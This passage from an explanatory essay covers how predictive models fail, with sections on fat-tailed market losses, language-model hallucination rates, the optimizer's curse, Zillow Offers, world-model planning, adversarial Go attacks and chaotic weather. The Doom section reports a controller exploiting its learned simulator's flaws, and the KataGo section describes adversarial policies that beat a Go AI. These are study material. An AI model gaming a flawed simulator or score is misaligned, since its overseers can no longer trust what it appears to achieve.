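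It is harder to choose a number for the chance of the event if the argument is wrong. Before the RHIC particle collider opened in New York, a safety analysis put the chance of it creating a dangerous kind of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was 0.3%, far more than the risk the argument was meant to measure. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers found a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been around to observe it. Even after the correction, the calculated risk was less than one in a trillion per year.

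For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument might lower the estimate as easily as raise it. But an estimate of one in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall. Because no argument is beyond doubt, the extra risk can never be removed completely, but Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments can make it small enough to accept. If a second argument for safety also had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the first, both would fail only once in 10,000 times, and the total risk in the example would drop to about one in a million. Physicists did something similar for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate at once. They also argued that, even if black holes did not evaporate, collisions in space would already have made similar ones, and any that could destroy the Earth quickly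 would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

### The losses of August 2007

Traders test this kind of reasoning more often than particle physicists do. In August 2007, several funds that traded on statistical models lost heavily within a few days. Khandani and Lo report that some of the most consistently profitable ones had lost 5% to 30% so far that month. David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

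Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out how often a daily loss of a given size should occur if returns follow the normal distribution, or bell curve:

| Size of loss | Expected once in |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 44 trading days |
| 3 | 3 years |
| 4 | 126 years |
| 5 | 14,000 years |
| 7 | 3.1 billion years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

Under a bell curve, a loss of 25 standard deviations has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸ on any day. Nobody should be that sure that returns follow a bell curve. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares the bell curve with Student's *t* distribution with a tail exponent of 2, in which extreme values are far more common. This *t* distribution has no finite standard deviation, so the comparison matches the two curves by scale. Under the *t* distribution, a loss of 10 times that scale happens once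 in 203 days, and a loss of 25 times that scale happens about once in 1,250 days.

Suppose a risk manager in 2006 had been 99% sure of the bell curve and had given the other 1% to the *t* distribution. By the formula for flawed arguments, the daily chance of a "25-standard-deviation" loss would have been about 0.01 × 1/1,250, or once in 125,000 trading days (500 years). The first such loss would still have been a great surprise, but it would have ruled out the bell curve, because it was more than 10¹³⁰ times as likely under the *t* distribution. The manager would then have had to expect more losses of that size, at least every few years.

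*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* applies the same reasoning to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners called the loss a "10 sigma" (ten standard deviation) event. Anyone who had seen even a one in ten billion chance that the bell curve was the wrong model would have had enough reason to reject it after such a loss. Dowd and colleagues are more dismissive of this defence. They accept that extreme losses are more likely in real markets than the bell curve implies, but say that even moving the decimal point in the probability a hundred places would make no practical difference. That is true of a change from 10⁻¹³⁸ to 10⁻³⁸, but a change to one in 1,250 would matter a good deal.

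Neither curve explains why the losses came several days in a row. The usual explanation is that many funds held similar shares. When one or more large funds sold theirs quickly, prices moved against the others, which then had to sell too. The funds' models did not include what other funds owned, and past returns gave little sign of it until the selling began.

The number of standard deviations also depends on the strategy and the past period used for comparison. *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!* (2010) examines a strategy that lost about 25% over three days in August 2007. This was a 7-standard-deviation loss based on how much the strategy's returns had varied in 2006, and it would happen once every 6.4 billion years if returns followed a bell curve. The paper defends the practice of reducing bets after losses reach a certain level, since this limits the damage from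 whatever the model has left out, even when no one knows what that is.

The economist John Kay notes that Viniar's successor also reported a "20-plus standard deviation" event, when the Swiss franc lost its peg to the euro in 2015. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits a bell curve to the daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from 2015 to 2022 and gets a standard deviation of 1.187%. The worst daily loss of the period, 13.8% on the paper's scale, was therefore nearly 12 standard deviations from the average.

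That paper looks for upper limits on the chance of a large loss that don't depend on choosing a probability curve. In one classical limit, the chance of a loss at least *k* standard deviations worse than average is at most 1/(1 + *k*²), whatever the distribution. For 25 standard deviations, this is 1 in 626. The limit is reliable only if the true standard deviation is known, and it is too loose for many everyday decisions, but anyone using it would not have treated such a loss as impossible.

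Goldman Sachs itself provides an example of a check that worked. *Risk Mismanagement* (The New York Times, 2009) reports that the bank largely escaped the mortgage losses that hit its rivals in the summer of 2007. In December 2006, the bank saw signs in its risk models and other indicators that something was slightly wrong and deserved a closer look. Viniar told the newspaper that the bank checked each business's profits and losses every day. Small discrepancies appeared months before the large mortgage losses, so people had time to act, whereas the trouble in August 2007 arrived within days.

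### Do language models know what they don't know?

Chatbots have an option that the coin learner lacked, which is to say that they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how well they use it with a set of questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

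hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess wrongly on questions they cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, the two lowest in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, had a rate of 50% that month. In November, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, although only one model knew more facts, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

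A model that knows more can therefore be less trustworthy when it answers. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply roughly the following results for every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
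|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6 | 4.6 | 36.9 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 79% |

Claude answered about seven more questions correctly than Gemini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. People who can easily check the answers might prefer Claude, but Gemini would be safer otherwise.

Leading models used to guess far more often. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that Google's best model had an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. It answered about 37 of every 100 questions wrongly and 57 correctly, so about 39% of its answers were wrong. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found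 that the hallucination rate had dropped from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Such a large drop suggests that developers can train a model to decline questions without reducing its knowledge. These older figures come from an easier set of questions, so they are not directly comparable with those for October and November.

The Decoder treats a high hallucination rate as a sign of overconfidence, but a perfectly calibrated model could have one too. The net score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. An answer with a probability *p* of being right therefore adds *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, so answering raises the expected score whenever *p* is above 50%. Suppose a calibrated model is 60% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions. To maximize its expected score, it answers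 them all, and it gets about 40 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declines. On a test that counts only right answers, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score.

A guess can harm users when the model presents it as fact. If the model gave its confidence as only 60%, users could decide whether that was good enough. The hallucination rate doesn't measure whether the model states its confidence, so a test of calibration also needs the model's stated probabilities.

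Declining to answer also helps mainly when a model lacks information. A model trained on many sources that repeat a false claim may express as much confidence in it as in a true one. A model could also identify the gaps in its factual recall accurately and still represent cause and effect poorly, because questions about recorded facts seldom test what would happen after an intervention.

### Unfamiliar inputs

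A system can also check whether a new case resembles its training data before it makes a prediction. Take the earlier example of a proxy, *X*, and the cause it stands in for, *Z*. Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation *r* is 0.95. A standard measure of how unusual a case is, the Mahalanobis distance *d*, allows for the correlation:

*d*² = (*x*² − 2*rxz* + *z*²) / (1 − *r*²)

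If *X* and *Z* are both 1.5, the distance is also about 1.5, which is ordinary. If *X* is 1.5 and *Z* is −1.5, the distance is 9.5. Each value is common on its own, but the combination almost never occurred in training, so the system can pass the case to a person.

This works only if someone has started measuring *Z*. A detector with only *X* would classify 1.5 as normal. Similarly, a detector at the university clinic would flag the unusually young patients but not the new virus with flu symptoms.

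A detector that flags only improbable inputs can miss evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a system has learned that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The most probable sequence of 200 tosses is then 200 heads in a row, since every tail makes a sequence less probable. The detector would not flag it, even though the model predicts about 140 heads and 200 is more than 9 standard deviations above that.

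Another method is to train several models and look for cases on which they disagree. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of the eye-disease system, which differed more on images from an unfamiliar camera, so their disagreement would have been a useful warning. Comparing models would not have helped with the asthma error, because the pneumonia models presumably shared it. Conformal prediction uses past errors to attach a margin of error to each forecast, but it normally assumes that new cases resemble the old ones.

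When the inputs look normal and the models agree, a system can detect an error only by checking its predictions against outcomes. If the clinic's model gave patients a 60% chance of flu and the new virus had cut the true chance to 30%, laboratory tests on 25 patients would probably reveal the error. The model would predict 15 cases and the tests would find about 7 or 8, a gap of three standard deviations. The same check may take ten years for a model that predicts heart disease over ten years.

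A model's errors are hardest to detect when it predicts rare disasters. Showing with 95% confidence that an event has a probability below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials in which it never happens, and confirming a probability of one in a billion would take far more. Ord and colleagues suggest testing such a model on smaller and more common accidents, and having one team attack the estimate while another defends it. Testing on common accidents can expose a bad model, but a model that passes may still be wrong about the extremes. A bell curve, for example, can describe most trading days quite well and still be badly wrong about days like those of August 2007.

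## What goes wrong when a system searches for the best plan inside its own model?

A test of accuracy averages a model's errors over whatever cases come up, but a planner uses the model to predict the results of many possible actions and picks the action with the best prediction. An action can have the best prediction because it is the best option or because the model overestimates it, so planners tend to pick actions that their models overestimate. Even if a model's predictions are right on average across all the options, they can be too optimistic on average for the ones a planner chooses.

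### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. Write μ for an option's true value and *V* for the estimate of it, and suppose that the errors average zero for every option. Let *j* be the option that is truly best and *i* the one with the highest estimate. *V*ᵢ is never below *V*ⱼ, so

average of *V*ᵢ ≥ average of *V*ⱼ = μⱼ ≥ average of μᵢ

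The chosen option's estimate is therefore too high on average whenever errors sometimes change which option looks best. Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly zero, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option then has an average estimate of 0.85. The gap grows with the number of options:

| Options of equal value | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
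|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

When the options differ in true value, the search also finds good ones. Suppose the true values vary as much as the errors, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The highest of 100 estimates is then about 3.55 units above the average, and about half of this advantage is error. Choosing that option is still sensible, because it is actually about 1.77 units better than a random pick, but someone who expected 3.55 would be disappointed. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. This conclusion still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some faulty simulation results in their paper in 2007.

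*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the optimizer's curse to overfitting. A developer who picks the settings with the lowest error on the training data should expect a higher error on new data, because the low error is partly luck.

### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to move each estimate towards the average. If *m* is the average true value, τ² the variance of the true values and σ² the variance of the errors, then for normal distributions

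corrected estimate = *m* + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (*V* − *m*)

When the two variances are equal, the correction halves the winner's advantage from 3.55 to 1.77, which is right on average. If some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can also change which option wins. Suppose the true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An estimate of 4 with an error variance of 3 becomes 1, while an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 becomes 1.6, so the second option now ranks higher.

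The correction works only if σ² is right, and an analyst can't determine it from the estimates alone. Their spread shows only the sum of the variance from real differences and the variance from error, which is 2 in the example with 100 options. If she attributed 1.6 of this to real differences and 0.4 to error, she would correct the winner's figure only to 2.84. To separate the two, she would need several independent estimates of each option or some actual outcomes.

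A few very unreliable estimates can do more damage. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of options and 10 for the other 1%, and nobody knows which are which. About 94% of the options with an estimate above 5 then come from the unreliable 1%, and the true advantage of those unreliable options averages only about a hundredth of the estimate. A search for the highest value would concentrate on the options the model estimates least accurately, and halving every estimate would barely help.

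Good scores don't protect against the winner's curse either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied the common practice of using a model to estimate the benefits of a policy chosen from data. They prove that large false benefits can appear even if the model is accurate, stable, well calibrated and of the right form, past treatments were assigned at random, and the analysts split their data into separate samples. They also ran a simulation based on matching refugees with places to live. Calibration on past records only checks predictions for the places people were sent, whereas a new policy would send each person wherever the prediction is highest.

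The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, finds that the best method for estimating the winner's value may not be the best for limiting the loss from a wrong choice.

### Zillow Offers

A buyer can face a similar selection effect without comparing options, because sellers decide which of its bids to accept. Zillow Offers, a business run by the American property website Zillow, bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

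Zillow reduced the stated value of its unsold homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million in losses for the next quarter. Inman (2021) reports that Zillow's home-buying segment lost $422 million in the third quarter, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) puts the loss from Zillow Offers at more than $380 million. Zillow closed the business, announced it would cut a quarter of its staff, and tried to sell about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion.

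An example with invented figures shows how accurate estimates could lead to such losses. A company's estimates of home values are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of $20,000, and it bids $20,000 below each estimate. Owners know what their homes are worth and will accept up to $20,000 less for a quick sale, so they sell only when the company's estimate is at least as high as the true value. On the homes it buys, the estimates are too high by an average of $16,000, so the company makes an average of $4,000 a home instead of the $20,000 it expected. If prices become harder to predict and the standard deviation rises to $30,000, the estimates are still right on average across all the homes it values, but they are too high by an average of $24,000 on the homes it buys, and the company loses an average of $4,000 a home.

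Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated", which fits this example. But another possible explanation is that Zillow misjudged the whole market. It was buying during the pandemic boom, and if it expected prices to rise faster than they did, its forecasts would have been too high for every home, including those it failed to buy.

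Zillow had also blamed a shortage of capacity, citing a backlog of renovations when it paused purchases in October, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). A backlog adds costs and delays sales, so it explains the pause better than it explains why Zillow overpaid.

Zillow could separate the effect of selection from that of a misjudged market by comparing its errors on the homes it bought with its errors on homes whose owners refused its offers. Its published results don't include this comparison. Selection affects any company that buys this way, so it probably contributed to the loss, but how much is unknown.

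### Small errors over many steps

Most plans have many steps, and the planner feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To reach 90%, it would have to be right 99.9% of the time at each step. If the errors cluster in the same sequences, more sequences will be entirely right. In the extreme case, where every sequence is either entirely right or entirely wrong, 99% would be right.

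For a quantity such as position, the result also depends on whether small errors grow. If each step adds an error of δ and multiplies the existing error by *L*, the error after *n* steps is

δ × (*L*ⁿ − 1) / (*L* − 1)

or simply *n*δ when *L* is 1. Suppose each step adds 1 millimetre. After 50 steps, the error is about 10 millimetres if *L* is 0.9, 50 millimetres if *L* is 1, and more than a metre if *L* is 1.1. A ball settling in a bowl behaves like the first case and a pole balanced on end like the last.

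*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that developers typically train a world model to predict one step ahead, although planning often needs predictions many steps ahead. A common remedy, model predictive control, is to carry out only the first few actions of a plan, observe the result and plan again. Each observation removes the accumulated error, but every new search can still favour actions whose predicted results are better than their real ones.

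### Agents that train in learned simulators

An agent can also practise inside a learned simulator, and may learn to exploit the simulator's flaws. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) is an early and well-known example. They used a version of the video game *Doom* in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games played with random moves and used them to train a neural network to simulate the game by predicting what would happen next, including whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this simulator and tested it in the real game.

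In early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also had access to the simulator's internal state, which made the simulator's flaws easier to exploit.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulator less predictable. They adjusted its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its predictions are, and trained a controller at each setting:

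| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves scored 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so its simulated score did not really depend on its moves. More randomness made the simulator's flaws harder to exploit reliably, and the best controller came from a simulator that was harder than the real game. But too much randomness made learning difficult, and Ha and Schmidhuber needed scores from the real game to see which temperature was best.

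Making the simulator more accurate may not solve the problem. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether more accurate models lead to better control. For one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, they trained 1,000 models and measured how well each predicted the next state and how well a planner performed with it. On test data that covered all the possible states, they found no clear relationship between prediction accuracy and the planner's performance.

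They then took a good model and searched for small changes that would make the planner fail without making the predictions worse. By changing only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its adjustable numbers, they cut the planner's average reward from 176 to 98 while slightly improving the model's fit to its test data. This shows that such models exist, though not that ordinary training often produces them. Still, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that recent research has often found no correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of the actions a planner chooses with it.

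Averaging a model's prediction error over all states gives too little weight to the few that matter for the task. Lambert and colleagues had some success giving states near the best path more weight in training, especially with small datasets. However, they had to know the best path in advance, and a planner normally doesn't.

### When a longer search gives a worse plan

If a planner selects for error, a longer search could make its plans worse. Tian, Wen and Li tested this on published world models in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (November 2026). Their main planner tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and tries 300 more sequences similar to those. It normally does this for 30 rounds, and the researchers carried out the plan it had after each one.

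In one task, an agent had to get through a door in a wall. The planner's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model predicted that the plans were getting steadily closer to the goal. The planner found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122. This resembles Goodhart's law, with the predicted distance to the goal as the target.

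The damage varied widely between tasks. In seven combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the others, the figure was 8% or less. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues had earlier found the same kind of planner fairly robust to model error in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025). They measured this on a maze task, where Tian and colleagues also found no lost solutions.

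Agrawal and colleagues had more trouble with planners that repeatedly adjust a plan in whichever direction most improves the predicted result. On the maze, these planners improved the predicted result but not the real one. The remedy that worked was to train the model on slightly altered states and actions, chosen to make its predictions as bad as possible. The planners then matched or beat the sampling planner in a tenth of the time.

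Developers also try to keep planners away from situations their models don't know well, by subtracting a penalty:

score = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

λ sets the size of the penalty. The uncertainty is often measured by how much several separately trained models disagree. If λ is 1, a plan with a predicted reward of 10 and a disagreement of 4 scores lower than one with a reward of 8 and a disagreement of 1. Like the Bayesian correction, the penalty lowers the least reliable estimates most, and it fails similarly if the measure of uncertainty is wrong. The models may also share an error, as the pneumonia models presumably did, and then their disagreement won't reveal it. Ha and Schmidhuber concluded that uncertainty estimates help but don't fully solve the problem.

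In tests by Tian and colleagues, measures of how unfamiliar a predicted future looks were poor at telling failing plans from working ones. None had an AUC above 0.63, because the search had already selected plans whose predicted futures looked normal. Keeping every action within the range of the training data helped on the wall task but not on a robot-arm task.

Their own remedy did better. They trained a small separate network to estimate the total movement between two successive predicted states, and the planner scored a plan lower if this estimate didn't match the plan's actions. Success on the wall task rose from 39% to 76%, and planning time increased by at most 3.1% on any model tested. Part of the original problem was that some recorded positions in the data didn't match the images. Training on corrected positions raised success to 82% without the movement check.

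### Tests with an agent in the loop

Most tests of world models would miss these failures. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) surveys 34 benchmarks and finds that all of them score the predictions without having an agent act on them. The alternative is a closed-loop test, in which an agent uses the model to choose an action, carries it out, observes the result and chooses again.

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested video-generating models in a closed loop. The agent proposed several plans, the model generated a video of each, and the agent carried out the plan that looked best. Success depended more on whether the video showed the movements in the plan than on how realistic it was. Further training on examples of actions and their results improved most of the models.

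The models were still useful. In a task where the agent moves around to identify a partly hidden object, the best one raised the success rate from 50% to 65%. On robot arm tasks, the success rate rose only from 44.5% to 46.5%, perhaps because contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of view. A weaker controller improved much more on the same tasks, from 24% to 45%.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also found that more planning helped. Raising the average number of simulations per attempt from 3 to 11 increased one model's success rate from 53% to 61%. This conflicts less with the wall task result than it seems to, because the two systems planned differently. The wall task planner examined 9,000 sequences for a single plan, which gave it many more chances to find an error in its model, and it did not stop to observe partway through. The agent in the video tests chose from a few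 reasonable proposals and checked the real result as it went.

A world model can also help people test a robot's controller without a robot. *ProWorld* (2026) compared simulated and real success rates for 12 combinations of controller and task and found a correlation of 0.95, against 0.33 and 0.67 for two rival models. Including recordings of failed attempts in its training data helped. Based on the fitted line, a controller that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 19% of the time with those recordings and 26% without them. These results cover a small set of existing controllers. If a developer used the same simulator to choose the best of thousands, the optimizer's curse would apply to the winner's score.

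### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

An opponent can search for a system's errors directly. KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its program includes the exact rules, so it can't mispredict what a move does to the board. But it can't search to the end of most games, so it relies on a neural network to estimate who is winning.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then captured. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the second program lost to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture,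 often until the move before.

Letting KataGo search more helped only partly. Even when it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, it lost 36 of 50 games. People can also learn the attack. A Go expert on the team studied the games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

People had played against KataGo since 2019 without exploiting this weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know. Ordinary games are an inefficient way to find such errors. If a losing position came up in one game in a million, testers would have only a 1% chance of seeing it in 10,000 games. But an opponent who knew how to reach it could do so in almost every game.

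KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with these rings. This stopped the original attack, but the attacking program began winning again after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested stronger repairs. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. Another replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the old type was causing the weakness.

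| Version attacked | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| After training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| After more such training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| After still more, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every version lost often to an attacker trained against it, and each of these attackers used some form of the ring. The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows are not a fair ranking of the defences. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. It beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but worked less well against deeper searches.

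The repairs made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Changing the type of network didn't remove the flaw, so Tseng and colleagues suspect it comes from how these programs learn, by playing against themselves. A program that never builds such rings in training gets little practice at judging them.

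Defending against one known attack takes little computing power, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. Finding all the attacks is difficult, though. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to fix particular blind spots was still under way in 2025.

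## Would a far more capable system escape these limits?

More training made KataGo harder to beat but did not make it safe from defeat. Greater capability reduces some kinds of error much more than others. In Shmueli's equation for a forecast's expected error, more training cases reduce the estimation variance, and a better model reduces the bias. The noise stays the same however good the model is, unless the inputs change.

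Suppose a county gets rain on half of all days at the coast and a tenth of days inland. If half the forecasts are for each area, a forecaster who knows only the overall rate of 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Knowing which area each forecast is for lowers it to 0.17. Nobody can do better without further information, such as the air pressure, so the amount of noise depends on what people can measure.

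| Source of error | What reduces it | Could a stronger system remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training cases | More cases | Nearly, for common events |
| An unmodelled variable | Measuring it | Yes, once someone thinks of it |
| A correlation mistaken for an effect | Experiments | Yes, where experiments are possible |
| A cause nobody has thought of | A wider search for hypotheses | Partly, but no one can tell how many remain |
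| Chaos | More precise measurement | No, though it can forecast somewhat further ahead |
| People who respond to the forecast | Modelling their responses | Not if they always do the opposite |

### Chaos and the starting measurement

In a chaotic system, two states that are almost identical at first grow apart exponentially. If the starting error is ε and it doubles every *d* days, it reaches a size *E* after

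horizon = *d* × log₂(*E*/ε) days

Suppose temperature errors double every two days, and a forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees and becomes useless once the error reaches 3.2 degrees. That takes five doublings, or ten days. A starting measurement a thousand times as precise allows about ten more doublings, or 20 more days. The next thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. A forecast a year ahead would need a starting error of about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁵ degrees, but temperature is an average over moving molecules and has no definite value at that precision.

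The benefit depends heavily on the doubling time, and Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory showing that predictability must eventually be lost does not give the rate. The two-week limit for weather forecasts came from a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues, who found a doubling time of five days in an early atmospheric model. A thousandfold improvement would extend forecasts by 50 days at that rate, but by ten days if the doubling time were one day.

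Chaos limits forecasts of particular events more than forecasts of averages. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a certain day next July, but records of past Julys give a well-calibrated probability. Something similar may be true of hurricanes. Kieu explains in The Conversation that conditions such as ocean temperature largely determine how strong a storm can get, while its actual strength fluctuates below that limit, perhaps chaotically. Even complete measurements of thousands of storms, taken every second, might not make those fluctuations predictable.

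### Does the weather have a fixed horizon?

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that for some fluids, more precise measurement cannot extend the forecast indefinitely, as the formula implies it could. These fluids obey deterministic laws, but an observer cannot tell them apart from fluids governed partly by chance. This is because errors grow faster in small features of the flow than in large ones, and then spread to the large ones.

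In the standard theory of turbulence, errors in features half as large take about 0.63 times as long to spread to the next size up. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that errors need five days to spread to the largest weather systems from features half their size. Even if the initial errors are confined to ever smaller features, the total time never exceeds

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

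| Size of the features with errors, compared with the largest | Days of warning if errors spread equally fast at every size | Days if they spread faster at small sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 1/8 | 15 | 10.1 |
| About 1/1,000 | 50 | 13.4 |
| About 1/1,000,000 | 100 | 13.5 |

Going from a thousandth to a millionth of the largest size gains only a couple of hours. This result depends on how much energy the small features have. If energy falls steeply enough as features get smaller, the ratio of 0.63 rises to 1 and the limit disappears. The main objection to Lorenz's calculation, described in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that it combined equations for a two-dimensional fluid with a pattern of energy typical of three-dimensional turbulence.

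*The real butterfly effect* (2014) left open whether the full equations of fluid motion have a fixed horizon, but found evidence for one in simulations and operational forecasts. The effect is intermittent, so an ensemble can show when a forecast is especially vulnerable to it. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, still considers a fixed horizon likely. But Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in large features may often limit today's forecasts of medium-sized weather systems more than errors in small features do, and the large errors are easier to reduce.

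The strongest challenge to the two-week limit comes from Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state until GraphCast's forecast matched the next two weeks of weather as closely as possible. The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they matched 32 days of weather instead, and those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and had some skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. Vonich and Hakim argue that such starting states should not exist if small disturbances always ruin a forecast within two weeks.

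However, they found these states using the later weather, which a real forecaster doesn't have. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults. When the researchers gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. They cite a much more modest estimate of what better measurement would achieve in practice: cutting the starting error to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

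AI weather models also lack the rapid error growth that Lorenz described. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. A network can learn how these motions usually affect the large ones without tracking them, so it avoids their errors. In a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks trained on coarse data for the slow variables alone predicted those variables about seven times as accurately as networks trained on everything. The version of Pangu-Weather that predicts 24 hours at a time was skilful for 9.3 days, but the version that predicts one hour at a time was skilful for only 2.0 days. The hourly version also feeds its own output back into itself 24 times as often, which gives errors more chances to build up.

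Leaving out a true cause can therefore improve a weather forecast for a different reason from the one Shmueli gave. The result also weakens the case for month-long forecasts. The absence of rapid error growth in GraphCast may be due to the lack of small motions in its training data, so it is weak evidence of how strongly those motions affect the real atmosphere. A more capable system will probably extend useful forecasts by some days, but nobody has shown that it could find the right starting state in time to forecast from it.

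### Small errors in the equations

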